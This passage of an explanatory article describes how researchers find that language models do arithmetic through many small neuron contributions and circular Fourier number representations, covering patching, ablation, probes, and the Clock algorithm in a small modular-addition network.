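# How language models do arithmetic by adding up many small neuron contributions

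## What happens inside a language model when it completes a sum

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody programs arithmetic into such a model, yet current ones answer short sums without writing intermediate steps. Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion learned weights that Meta released in 2024, completes "226 - 68 =" with "158". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and reports that the model gets 96 per cent of such subtractions right when both numbers are between 0 and 300.

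Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what computation it performs. Arithmetic suits this work well because nobody disputes the right answer and researchers can generate thousands of test cases. But the model's answer seems to come from adding up many small contributions, and a total made of thousands of terms may not have any explanation shorter than the list of terms.

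### From tokens to a score for every answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. The Llama 3 family has a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The prompt is therefore four tokens long (226, the minus sign, 68, the equals sign). The answer, 158, is a single token, so the model must produce all three digits in one prediction.

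At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It starts out as a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. It is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have written so far:

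stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. The stream at the equals sign starts with no information about 226 or 68, so attention has to bring it there.

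The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the incoming stream, its activation, and multiplies a fixed output vector by that number. With a for activations and v for output vectors, the layer adds

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

to the stream. The activations change with every prompt, while training has fixed the output vectors once and for all. In GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights, the activation comes from one weighted sum of the stream passed through a nonlinear function. Llama 3 multiplies two such quantities together, but the sum over neurons keeps the same form.

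After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the equals sign with a vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, or score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream was built by addition, the logit is also a sum of contributions. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) write one neuron's contribution as a × (v · u), its activation times a score that never changes.

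Suppose a neuron has activation 2, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the vector for 158 and 0.1 with the vector for 157. The neuron adds 0.6 to the logit for 158 and 0.2 to the logit for 157. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of 158 against 157 by about 1.5. Ten such neurons together multiply the odds by about 55, so many small contributions can determine the answer if enough of them favor the same number. This calculation covers only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, and it ignores the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream before computing them. A neuron in a middle layer also changes the input to every later layer.

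### Reading the stream and interfering with it

Researchers can read the residual stream without changing it in two ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on vectors from one layer and one position to test whether the answer can be recovered there. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer out of about a thousand. In Llama 3 8B, the probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's final step to it, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of tokens. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it shows which tokens that neuron promotes. Both methods show what information can be read from a vector, but not whether later layers use it.

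In activation patching, researchers copy an internal activation from one run of the model into another. To test one component on the prompt "226 - 68 =", they first run the model on a different sum, say "21 + 17 =", and save the component's output at one position. They then run the model on "226 - 68 =", replace the component's output at that position with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises, the component carried information that affects the answer. Nikankin and colleagues score the effect by averaging the relative rise in the probability of the other prompt's answer and the relative fall in the probability of the right one.

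*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Putting a foreign activation into an intact run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting an intact activation into a foreign run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. If two components can each produce the answer alone, breaking only one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. Real models contain such backups, and the paper cites a case where other components compensated for about 70 per cent of a disabled component's contribution.

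Another limit is that patching components one at a time generally cannot show whether their contributions add up. A component that moves a logit by 0.5 when patched alone may move it by a different amount after another component has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows this limit and reports a test for such interactions between two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, in a task about completing sentences with the right name. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its usual size. This suggests that the effects of these two heads nearly add up, but a sum over thousands of neurons leaves far more room for interactions.

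Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant. If the prompts are all arithmetic, the averaged activation can still indicate that a number comes next, but not which number.

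Mean ablation also gives a way to test a proposed explanation. Choose a set of components, the circuit c, hold everything else at its mean, and see how much of the model's performance is left. This is the circuit's faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues define as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is this ratio with only the circuit working, NL(∅) is the ratio with every component set to its mean, and NL(M) is the ratio in the full model. When the model answers correctly, NL(M) is 1. In that case, if NL(∅) were 0.5 and NL(c) were 0.98, faithfulness would be 0.96.

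The figure for their circuit in Llama 3 8B is also 0.96, averaged over the four operations. An average this high can still include wrong answers. On a prompt where NL(c) is 0.98, another token has outscored the right one, so the reduced model gets the sum wrong. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for several published circuits change considerably with small choices about how to ablate. They also point out that the whole network is trivially faithful to itself, so a score means little without knowing how much of the model the circuit leaves out.

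### Where the answer appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to produce the first general map of arithmetic in pretrained models. They gave the models two worked examples followed by a question such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", and measured the effect of each attention and MLP layer at every position. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the strong effects came from the first MLP layer at the two operands, attention at the last position in layers 11 to 18, and MLP layers at the last position around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and the later MLP layers turn them into a result.

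A large effect at layer 20 does not prove that the layer carries the result, since a layer that only passed the operands along would show one too. So Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, a component that carries operands should have about the same effect as before, while one that carries the result should have almost none. The effect of attention changed little, as expected if it carries operands. The late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) fell sharply in all four models, as expected if they carry the result. It fell from 40.2 to 4.4 per cent in GPT-J and from 43.2 to 5.8 per cent in Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model. In LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, it fell from 36.1 and 33.5 per cent respectively to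 about 7.5.

The pattern is also fairly specific to calculation. The late MLP layers accounted for only 8.7 per cent of the effect when GPT-J had to retrieve a number already stated in the prompt, and 4.2 per cent when it answered factual questions. In Pythia 2.8B, the late MLP site was almost absent on three-operand sums before fine-tuning, and it emerged once training had raised accuracy to about 40 per cent. The study treats each layer as a block, so it locates where the result enters the stream but doesn't show how the layer calculates it.

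Later work on Llama 3 8B confirmed this account and made it more precise. Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads, together with the MLP layers, are enough for a faithfulness of 0.98 on subtraction, but multiplication needs twenty heads to reach 0.90. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies information from a single position to the last. The head in layer 2 copies the operator, the one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and the one in layer 16 copies the first.

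Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found the same two layers with a different method. They kept all tokens from exchanging information about the particular operands for roughly the first half of the model, then let the last position draw on the others only in layers 15 and 16. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the full model gets right. They call this measure faithfulness, and it is stricter than a ratio of logits. With two operands the figure was 98.7 per cent for subtraction, but 85.4 for addition and 71.0 for multiplication, so this restricted flow of information does not fully account for how the model does arithmetic. The result is compatible with a head that fetches the operator as early as layer 2, because the ablation averaged over prompts that share the same operator and so left information about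 the operator in place.

From there on, in the second half of the model, the calculation depends only on the vector at the last position and the MLP layers that add to it. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, switched off all attention from layer 18 onwards, counting from one, and three-digit addition stayed at least 99.9 per cent accurate on sums the model had got right. Switching it off from one layer earlier reduced accuracy to about zero.

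### Three questions about a distributed computation

We can know where in the model the answer appears without knowing whether there is a short explanation of how the model produces it. People often call such a computation "distributed", but this conflates three questions that can have different answers.

The computation needs many neurons. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues kept about 200 neurons in each of sixteen layers. That is about 3,200 neurons in total, though only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers.

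Some neurons can be described briefly, such as one that fires when the result of the sum lies between 150 and 180. A neuron that fires on a scatter of unrelated number pairs may have no description shorter than a table of its activations.

A third question is whether one short rule describes how the parts combine, and the answers to the other two don't settle it. Geva and colleagues, studying GPT-2 on ordinary text, could often name a theme for the tokens that a single neuron's output vector promotes, but much less often for the output of the whole layer, so the parts were easier to describe than their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark report something close to the reverse for addition in GPT-J. Many MLP layers contribute to the vector at the last position, yet at some layers a nine-term formula that places the answer on a line and four circles fits that vector better than a standard statistical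 summary with 27 dimensions.

A computation can thus involve thousands of neurons, some of them hard to describe individually, and still have a compact explanation if their total follows a simple rule. A formula for the total is only part of that explanation, which must also show how the neurons' separate activations and output vectors produce the total.

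## How models store numbers on circles

The formula that fits GPT-J's vectors places the answer on a line and four circles. Most language models also have circles of this kind in their number embeddings, the learned vectors that represent number tokens before the first layer runs.

### The number 17 on four circles

A circle takes up two directions in a vector. For a chosen period T, one direction holds the cosine and the other the sine of an angle that grows with the number n:

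(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

This pair is a Fourier feature. It puts n on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 360° × n/T. Increasing n by T adds one full turn and leads back to the same point, so the circle holds only the remainder of n after division by T, written n mod T. The number 17 has these positions:

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Point | Distance to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 2 |
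| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 1.18 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 0.06 |

On the period-10 circle, 17 shares its point with 7, 27 and every other number that ends in 7. The period-100 circle separates 17 from 7 and 27, but not from 117. To tell 17 from 117, a model needs a circle with a longer period or a direction along which values grow with the number's size.

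The last column shows why several circles are better than one. If noise shifts every point by about 0.1, the shift is larger than the gap between neighbors on the period-100 circle, so 17 could be mistaken for 16 or 18. On the period-10 circle, the same noise leaves the last digit clear. A long-period circle therefore gives a number's rough size, while a short-period circle gives its exact remainder after division by the period. The last digit already determines whether a number is odd, but odd and even numbers alternate around the period-10 circle, so no straight line separates them. The period-2 circle is useful because it places them at two opposite points, which a straight line can separate.

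To find such features, researchers apply the discrete Fourier transform to the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to N − 1:

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × e^(−2πiνn)

Here ν is the frequency, 1 divided by the period, and the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine in one term. If the embeddings contain a component that repeats every ten numbers, the terms reinforce one another at ν = 1/10, and the power |F(ν)|² has a spike there. A repeating pattern that is not a pure sine wave also produces spikes at its harmonics, whose periods are the pattern's period divided by 2, 3, 4 and so on. For period 10, these are 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.

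### Why decimal text favors periods 2, 5 and 10

*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more frequent than others of similar size. One likely reason is that a writer can use 100 to mean 103 but can't use 103 to mean 100. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) had found the same preference in Dutch, English, German and French. Jansen and Pollmann define roundness more narrowly than divisibility by ten. For example, 200 has the property they call "10-ness" because it is a single digit times a power of ten, but 210 does not.

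If multiples of ten occur more often than their neighbors, a list of how often each number occurs has a pattern that repeats every ten entries. The list's Fourier transform then has spikes at period 10 and its harmonics. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on the number tokens in a training corpus, with no model involved, and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

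Frequency gives only one value per number, but a circle needs two directions. The contexts in which words occur can supply them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* for word-embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If the number of times two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, each month's row in the table of co-occurrences is the previous month's row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are sine and cosine waves, so the learned vectors place the months on a circle. Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives a curve with ripples. The circle of months remained when the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

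This result does not explain why period 10 stands out for numbers. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence decays smoothly with distance for months and years, which makes the waves steadily weaker as their frequency increases. A spike at 10 requires a decimal pattern in the text, such as contexts that favor numbers with the same last digit.

Different models end up with nearly the same frequencies. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. The comparison left out models with more than 30 billion weights, one of which, OLMo 2 32B, is a known exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found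 little of the wave pattern in that model's embeddings, yet the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. So accurate addition does not require circles in the embeddings, although this model may build them in later layers.

### Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) provided the early evidence that a pretrained model adds with these features in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." They kept both numbers to at most 260 so that every answer was a single token. The model then answered 99.74 per cent of held-out questions correctly.

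Zhou and colleagues converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the candidate answers from 0 to 520, then took the Fourier transform across those candidates. A wave of period 2 means the layer raises the logit of every second number. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favored even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 favored numbers with the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. The five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to identify 108.

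They next removed waves to see what the model would lose. Their filter deletes the part of a layer's output that would put the chosen waves into the logits, and changes the rest as little as possible. They set the boundary between low and high frequencies at a period of about 10, with period 10 itself on the high side. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Layers filtered | Low frequencies removed (long periods) | High frequencies removed (short periods) |
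|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long-period components from the MLP outputs made the model miss by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing the short-period components from the attention outputs made it miss by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded from these errors that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly perform modular addition, which finds the remainder of the sum.

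The MLP layers evidently carry information about the remainder too. Removing the short periods from them lowers accuracy by under two points when attention is intact, but by about 51 points when those periods have already been removed from attention. Attention can therefore make up for the loss, much like the backup components that one-at-a-time patching misses. The filter also deletes anything else in the same directions, possibly including the operands' digits on their way to the MLP layers. The drop to 78.4 per cent therefore doesn't prove that attention performs the modular addition itself. It's compatible with the later evidence from other models that attention fetches the operands and MLP layers calculate.

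Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same questions from random weights. It reached 94.44 per cent accuracy and showed no Fourier spikes. Its answers were never off by more than 2, so it had learned their rough size without the exact remainder. The much smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent in all five runs when it started with frozen pretrained token embeddings. The pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that makes addition far easier to learn. Fourier features are the likely explanation, but the experiment transplanted whole embeddings and did not test those features separately.

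Models that were not fine-tuned on addition make similar errors. When GPT-J was given four worked examples, 93 per cent of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. All of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given no examples, were also off by a multiple of 10.

### Separate digits or one value

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from errors like these. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers each to Llama 3 8B, and most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. When the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 834. A model that added noisy quantities on a number line would be more likely to produce 834.

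A test of comparing two numbers gave a similar result. When the numbers differed in only one digit, the model picked the larger one 94 per cent of the time for the units digit, 97 per cent for the tens and 92 per cent for the hundreds. It was no more accurate when the numbers differed by several hundred than when they differed by a few units.

Levy and Geva then trained circular probes on the models' internal vectors. For each digit position, they fitted a probe to find two directions in which the digits 0 to 9 lie evenly spaced around a circle, so that the angle gives the digit. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit of a number right in 91 per cent of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens. Probes for digits in base 5 reached 67 and 72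 per cent respectively, and those for most other bases stayed below 20 per cent. A probe trained to read the whole value from one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

Despite that last failure, the embedding does contain the whole number, but in several periodic components that a probe has to combine. Neighboring numbers on a circle with 2,000 positions are only 0.18° apart, so even slight noise hides the answer. Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe that combines many sine and cosine waves of different periods, and tested it on numbers left out of its training data. It recovered the exact value from the embedding with near-perfect accuracy in nearly all the models they examined.

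The digit probes also don't show that the model stores separate digits. On a smooth period-100 circle, the numbers from 10 to 19 occupy the angles from 36° to 68.4°, and 20 follows at 72°. A probe can therefore read the tens digit from the angle, even if the model has no separate feature for it. Good scores in base 10 are consistent with both digit circles and Fourier features with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000.

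### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, asked what can be concluded from a Fourier spike. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined. These included Transformers (the design described so far) from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

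They then trained several networks of roughly 300 million weights on the same ten billion tokens of web text, and tested whether a linear probe could read n mod T from the embedding of n. Their score, Cohen's κ, corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the Transformer scored 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10. The score of 85 means that the probe got about 87 per cent of the remainders right. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 95 and 78 at those periods. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance for every period, although its embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer's. The raw token frequencies also had the Fourier spikes but scored at chance.

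Theorem 1 in their paper explains how this can happen. We can group the numbers by their remainder when divided by T, so that for T = 10 one group contains 7, 17, 27 and so on. The total power at period T and its harmonics, divided by N, equals the variance between the groups' average embeddings. A spike therefore shows that the averages differ, but not how widely the members of each group scatter around their average.

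The theorem's first part concerns the case of no power at all. All the averages then coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. This is slightly too strong. If three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, yet a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. The flaw does not affect the second part, which is the one that matters for reading spectra: embeddings can have as much power at period T as one likes while no linear probe does more than marginally better than chance. The proof constructs embeddings that consist of a single number:

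e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

The term ⌊n/T⌋ counts how many complete Ts fit into n. With T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999, the size of B determines whether a linear probe can read the last digit. If B is 0.03, then 17 lies at 5 × 7 + 0.03 × 1 = 35.03. Every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts separate the ten groups. If B is 31, then 17 lies at 5 × 7 + 31 × 1 = 66, between 20 at 62 and 21 at 67, and the groups are mixed together along the whole line. A linear probe with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals. Each long interval contains all ten last digits in nearly equal numbers, so the probe gets at best about 11 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

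The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases. It equals N × A²(T² − 1)/12, which does not depend on B because the second term shifts every group's average by the same amount.

The LSTM resembles the second case, but in many dimensions instead of one. Fu and colleagues computed the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them, along the direction where this ratio is largest, and found it was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the Transformer. A Fourier spike alone therefore does not show that a model can use the structure. The filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL are better evidence because they changed the model's answers.

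Large pretrained models do pass the stricter test. Fu and colleagues obtained scores above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights. Scores for remainders after division by 7 were at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, the largest, which scored 84.

### What training has to supply

To find out where readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues changed the training text of their Transformer in controlled ways. Every version still produced the spikes, but the probe scores at period 10 varied widely:

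| Change to the training text | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number visible to any other | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

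The last change preserves only how often each number occurs, so frequencies are enough to produce the spikes but not readable remainders, which also depend on the surrounding words and other nearby numbers. Breaking the link between the words and particular numbers lowers the score to 28.8, and hiding the other numbers lowers it to 45.0.

Results on the same text also depend on the network's architecture and the rule used to update its weights. The Transformer scored 85.4 with a newer update rule called Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. The LSTM improved from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10 after the researchers added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer.

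Models can also learn number circles without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained other Transformers from random weights on only addition. When the operands had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, the models developed sharp spikes in the spectrum and near-perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10. When the sums went up to 999, so that each number was one token, the spectrum varied with the update rule and the random seed, and the probe scores stayed near chance.

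The difference comes from wraparound. In 123,456 + 200,700 = 324,156, the last token of the answer is 156, the remainder of 456 + 700 after division by 1,000. A model that writes sums in several tokens has to learn addition modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. A sum that fits into one token never wraps around. In a control experiment on six-digit addition, a model whose tokenizer gave most numbers their own token showed neither the expected spikes nor readable remainders. This may also explain why the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights lacked Fourier features, since it had seen only single-token sums. Its results therefore don't show that a model needs pretraining on text to learn them.

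The number base determines which remainders probes can read from the model. After training on addition in base 15, probes recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly, while training in base 16 gave no perfect probes. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes and 16 is not, so only addition in bases 10 and 15 splits into smaller independent problems. This explanation looks incomplete because 2 divides 16, so by their wraparound argument at least odd and even numbers should become separable in base 16, and they did not.

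*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that the way models represent digits also depends on training when they learn to multiply. A model trained with written intermediate steps that were gradually removed arranged the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism. A period-5 circle forms the pentagon, and a period-2 feature separates the even digits at one end from the odd ones at the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same task produced no obvious pattern.

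### Changing a number by moving it on its circle

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is available. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on addition, the model first trained on normal text learned faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. This suggests that having remainders that a probe can read helps, but the second model also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from normal text.

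Levy and Geva tested more directly whether the model uses these circles. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the number's vector along the two directions of one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite point, five places on, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 15 per cent of the time for the hundreds and units digits and 10 per cent for the tens. About half of the answers came close. Shifting the vector along a single line for the number's value, as an earlier study had done, worked less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but most flips did not produce the exact number intended. Levy and Geva suggest that the model also holds the number in other forms, or that some information has already left that position before layer 3. If the circles are Fourier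 features, flips may also fail because flipping one circle leaves the longer periods encoding the old number.

Later in the computation, models represent the answer on circles too. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a model in which the results of additions and subtractions show almost no order by last digit at layer 34, form a circle at layer 35 and are clearly arranged by layer 38. When other models were about to get a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues moved the model's internal vector towards the wave pattern of the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of the division errors. Because the experimenters supplied the right answer, this shows that later layers can read the pattern, but it doesn't show that an imprecise pattern caused the errors. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), probes trained on plain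 addition could also steer Llama's answers to questions about cyclic concepts such as weekdays, which is strong evidence that the model uses the same circles for both.

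## The mathematics of adding angles, and small networks where it is worked out

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. With a period of 10, the number 18 lies at 288° and 4 lies at 144°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 22. The Clock algorithm performs this addition on several circles at once and picks the number that best fits all the results. Its name comes from reading a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

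A network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. Adding the cosines and sines of two angles does not give the cosine and sine of their sum.

### Why adding angles takes multiplication

Let α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T be the angles of the operands a and b on the circle with period T. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of their sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

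sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 18 and 4 on the period-10 circle, the cosines are 0.31 and −0.81 and the sines are −0.95 and 0.59. The first identity gives −0.25 + 0.56 = 0.31, the cosine of 72°, and the second gives 0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95, the sine of 72°.

Each term multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. No sum of two separate functions, f(α) + g(β), can replace these products. If one could, cos(0° + 0°) + cos(180° + 180°) would have to equal cos(0° + 180°) + cos(180° + 0°), because both sides would be the sum of the same four terms: f(0°), f(180°), g(0°) and g(180°). But the left side is 2 and the right side is −2.

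Because the residual stream only adds, the products have to come from inside a layer. Attention can supply them because it multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the tokens. A neuron in an older model has only one weighted sum, such as x + y. If its activation function squared that sum, the result would be x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy. Real activation functions don't give the product this simply, but the gated neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums directly.

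Reading out the answer requires no further products of this kind. For a candidate answer n with the angle γ = 2πn/T,

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The values cos γ and sin γ are constants for each candidate, so the model can hold them in the fixed weights that produce the logits. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when n lies at the same point on the circle as a + b. The last step adds up the results from all the circles:

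score(n) = Σ cos(2π(a + b − n)/T), summed over the periods T

### Adding 18 and 4 on six circles

The following example scores the candidates from 0 to 99 as answers to 18 + 4. It uses periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports for addition neurons in Llama, and gives every circle the same weight. The last four columns show what each circle adds to a candidate's score.

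| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | 22 | 21 and 23 | 2 and 42 | 62 and 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 1 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
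| Total | | | | 6 | 3.06 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

No circle could settle the answer alone. The period-2 circle gives the same score to all fifty even candidates. The period-100 circle gives 22 the highest score, but only by 1 to 0.998 over its neighbors. Adding the scores from all six circles puts 22 ahead of its closest rivals by 2.5. If these scores were logits, 22 would be about 12 times as likely as 42, and with all the weights four times as large it would be about 22,000 times as likely. A model would have to make the period-100 circle's weight more than 1,200 times as large to get a lead of 2.5 from that circle alone, which would magnify any noise by the same factor.

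The circles rule out different mistakes. Without period 2, the answer scores 5 and its neighbors 4.06, so its lead shrinks to 0.94. Without periods 50 and 100, the candidates 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 all tie at 4. All six circles together cannot rule out 122, which would also score 6 because all six periods divide 100.

### A small transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a network they had trained only to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The neurons use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

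The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Such a late jump is called grokking, and the researchers set out to explain it.

The trained network places the numbers on circles whose periods differ from the decimal periods of a language model. Because 113 has to land on the same point as 0, counting from 0 to 113 goes around each circle a whole number of times, k, which gives a period of 113/k. This network mainly used the circles with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the k = 14 circle, numbers eight apart almost coincide, so a candidate answer that is off by eight scores 0.998. On the k = 35 circle, numbers eight apart are nearly opposite each other, and the same candidate scores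 −0.99. As in the example with 18 and 4, wrong answers that score well on one circle are marked down by another.

Nanda and colleagues supported their account with several kinds of evidence. The matrix that turns the 512 activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. Removing them leaves less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. The cosine or sine of the sum's angle explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along these directions.

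The ablations show that the network depends on this structure. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance. Keeping only these five reduced the loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, by 70 per cent. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the activations instead, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

Most individual neurons also had a simple form. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of sines and cosines at one frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variance, and replacing the activations with these formulas did not change the accuracy. But the formulas were fitted to each neuron's behavior, and they don't explain why a sum of ReLU neurons, none of which multiplies anything, produces such clean products.

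### The Pizza algorithm

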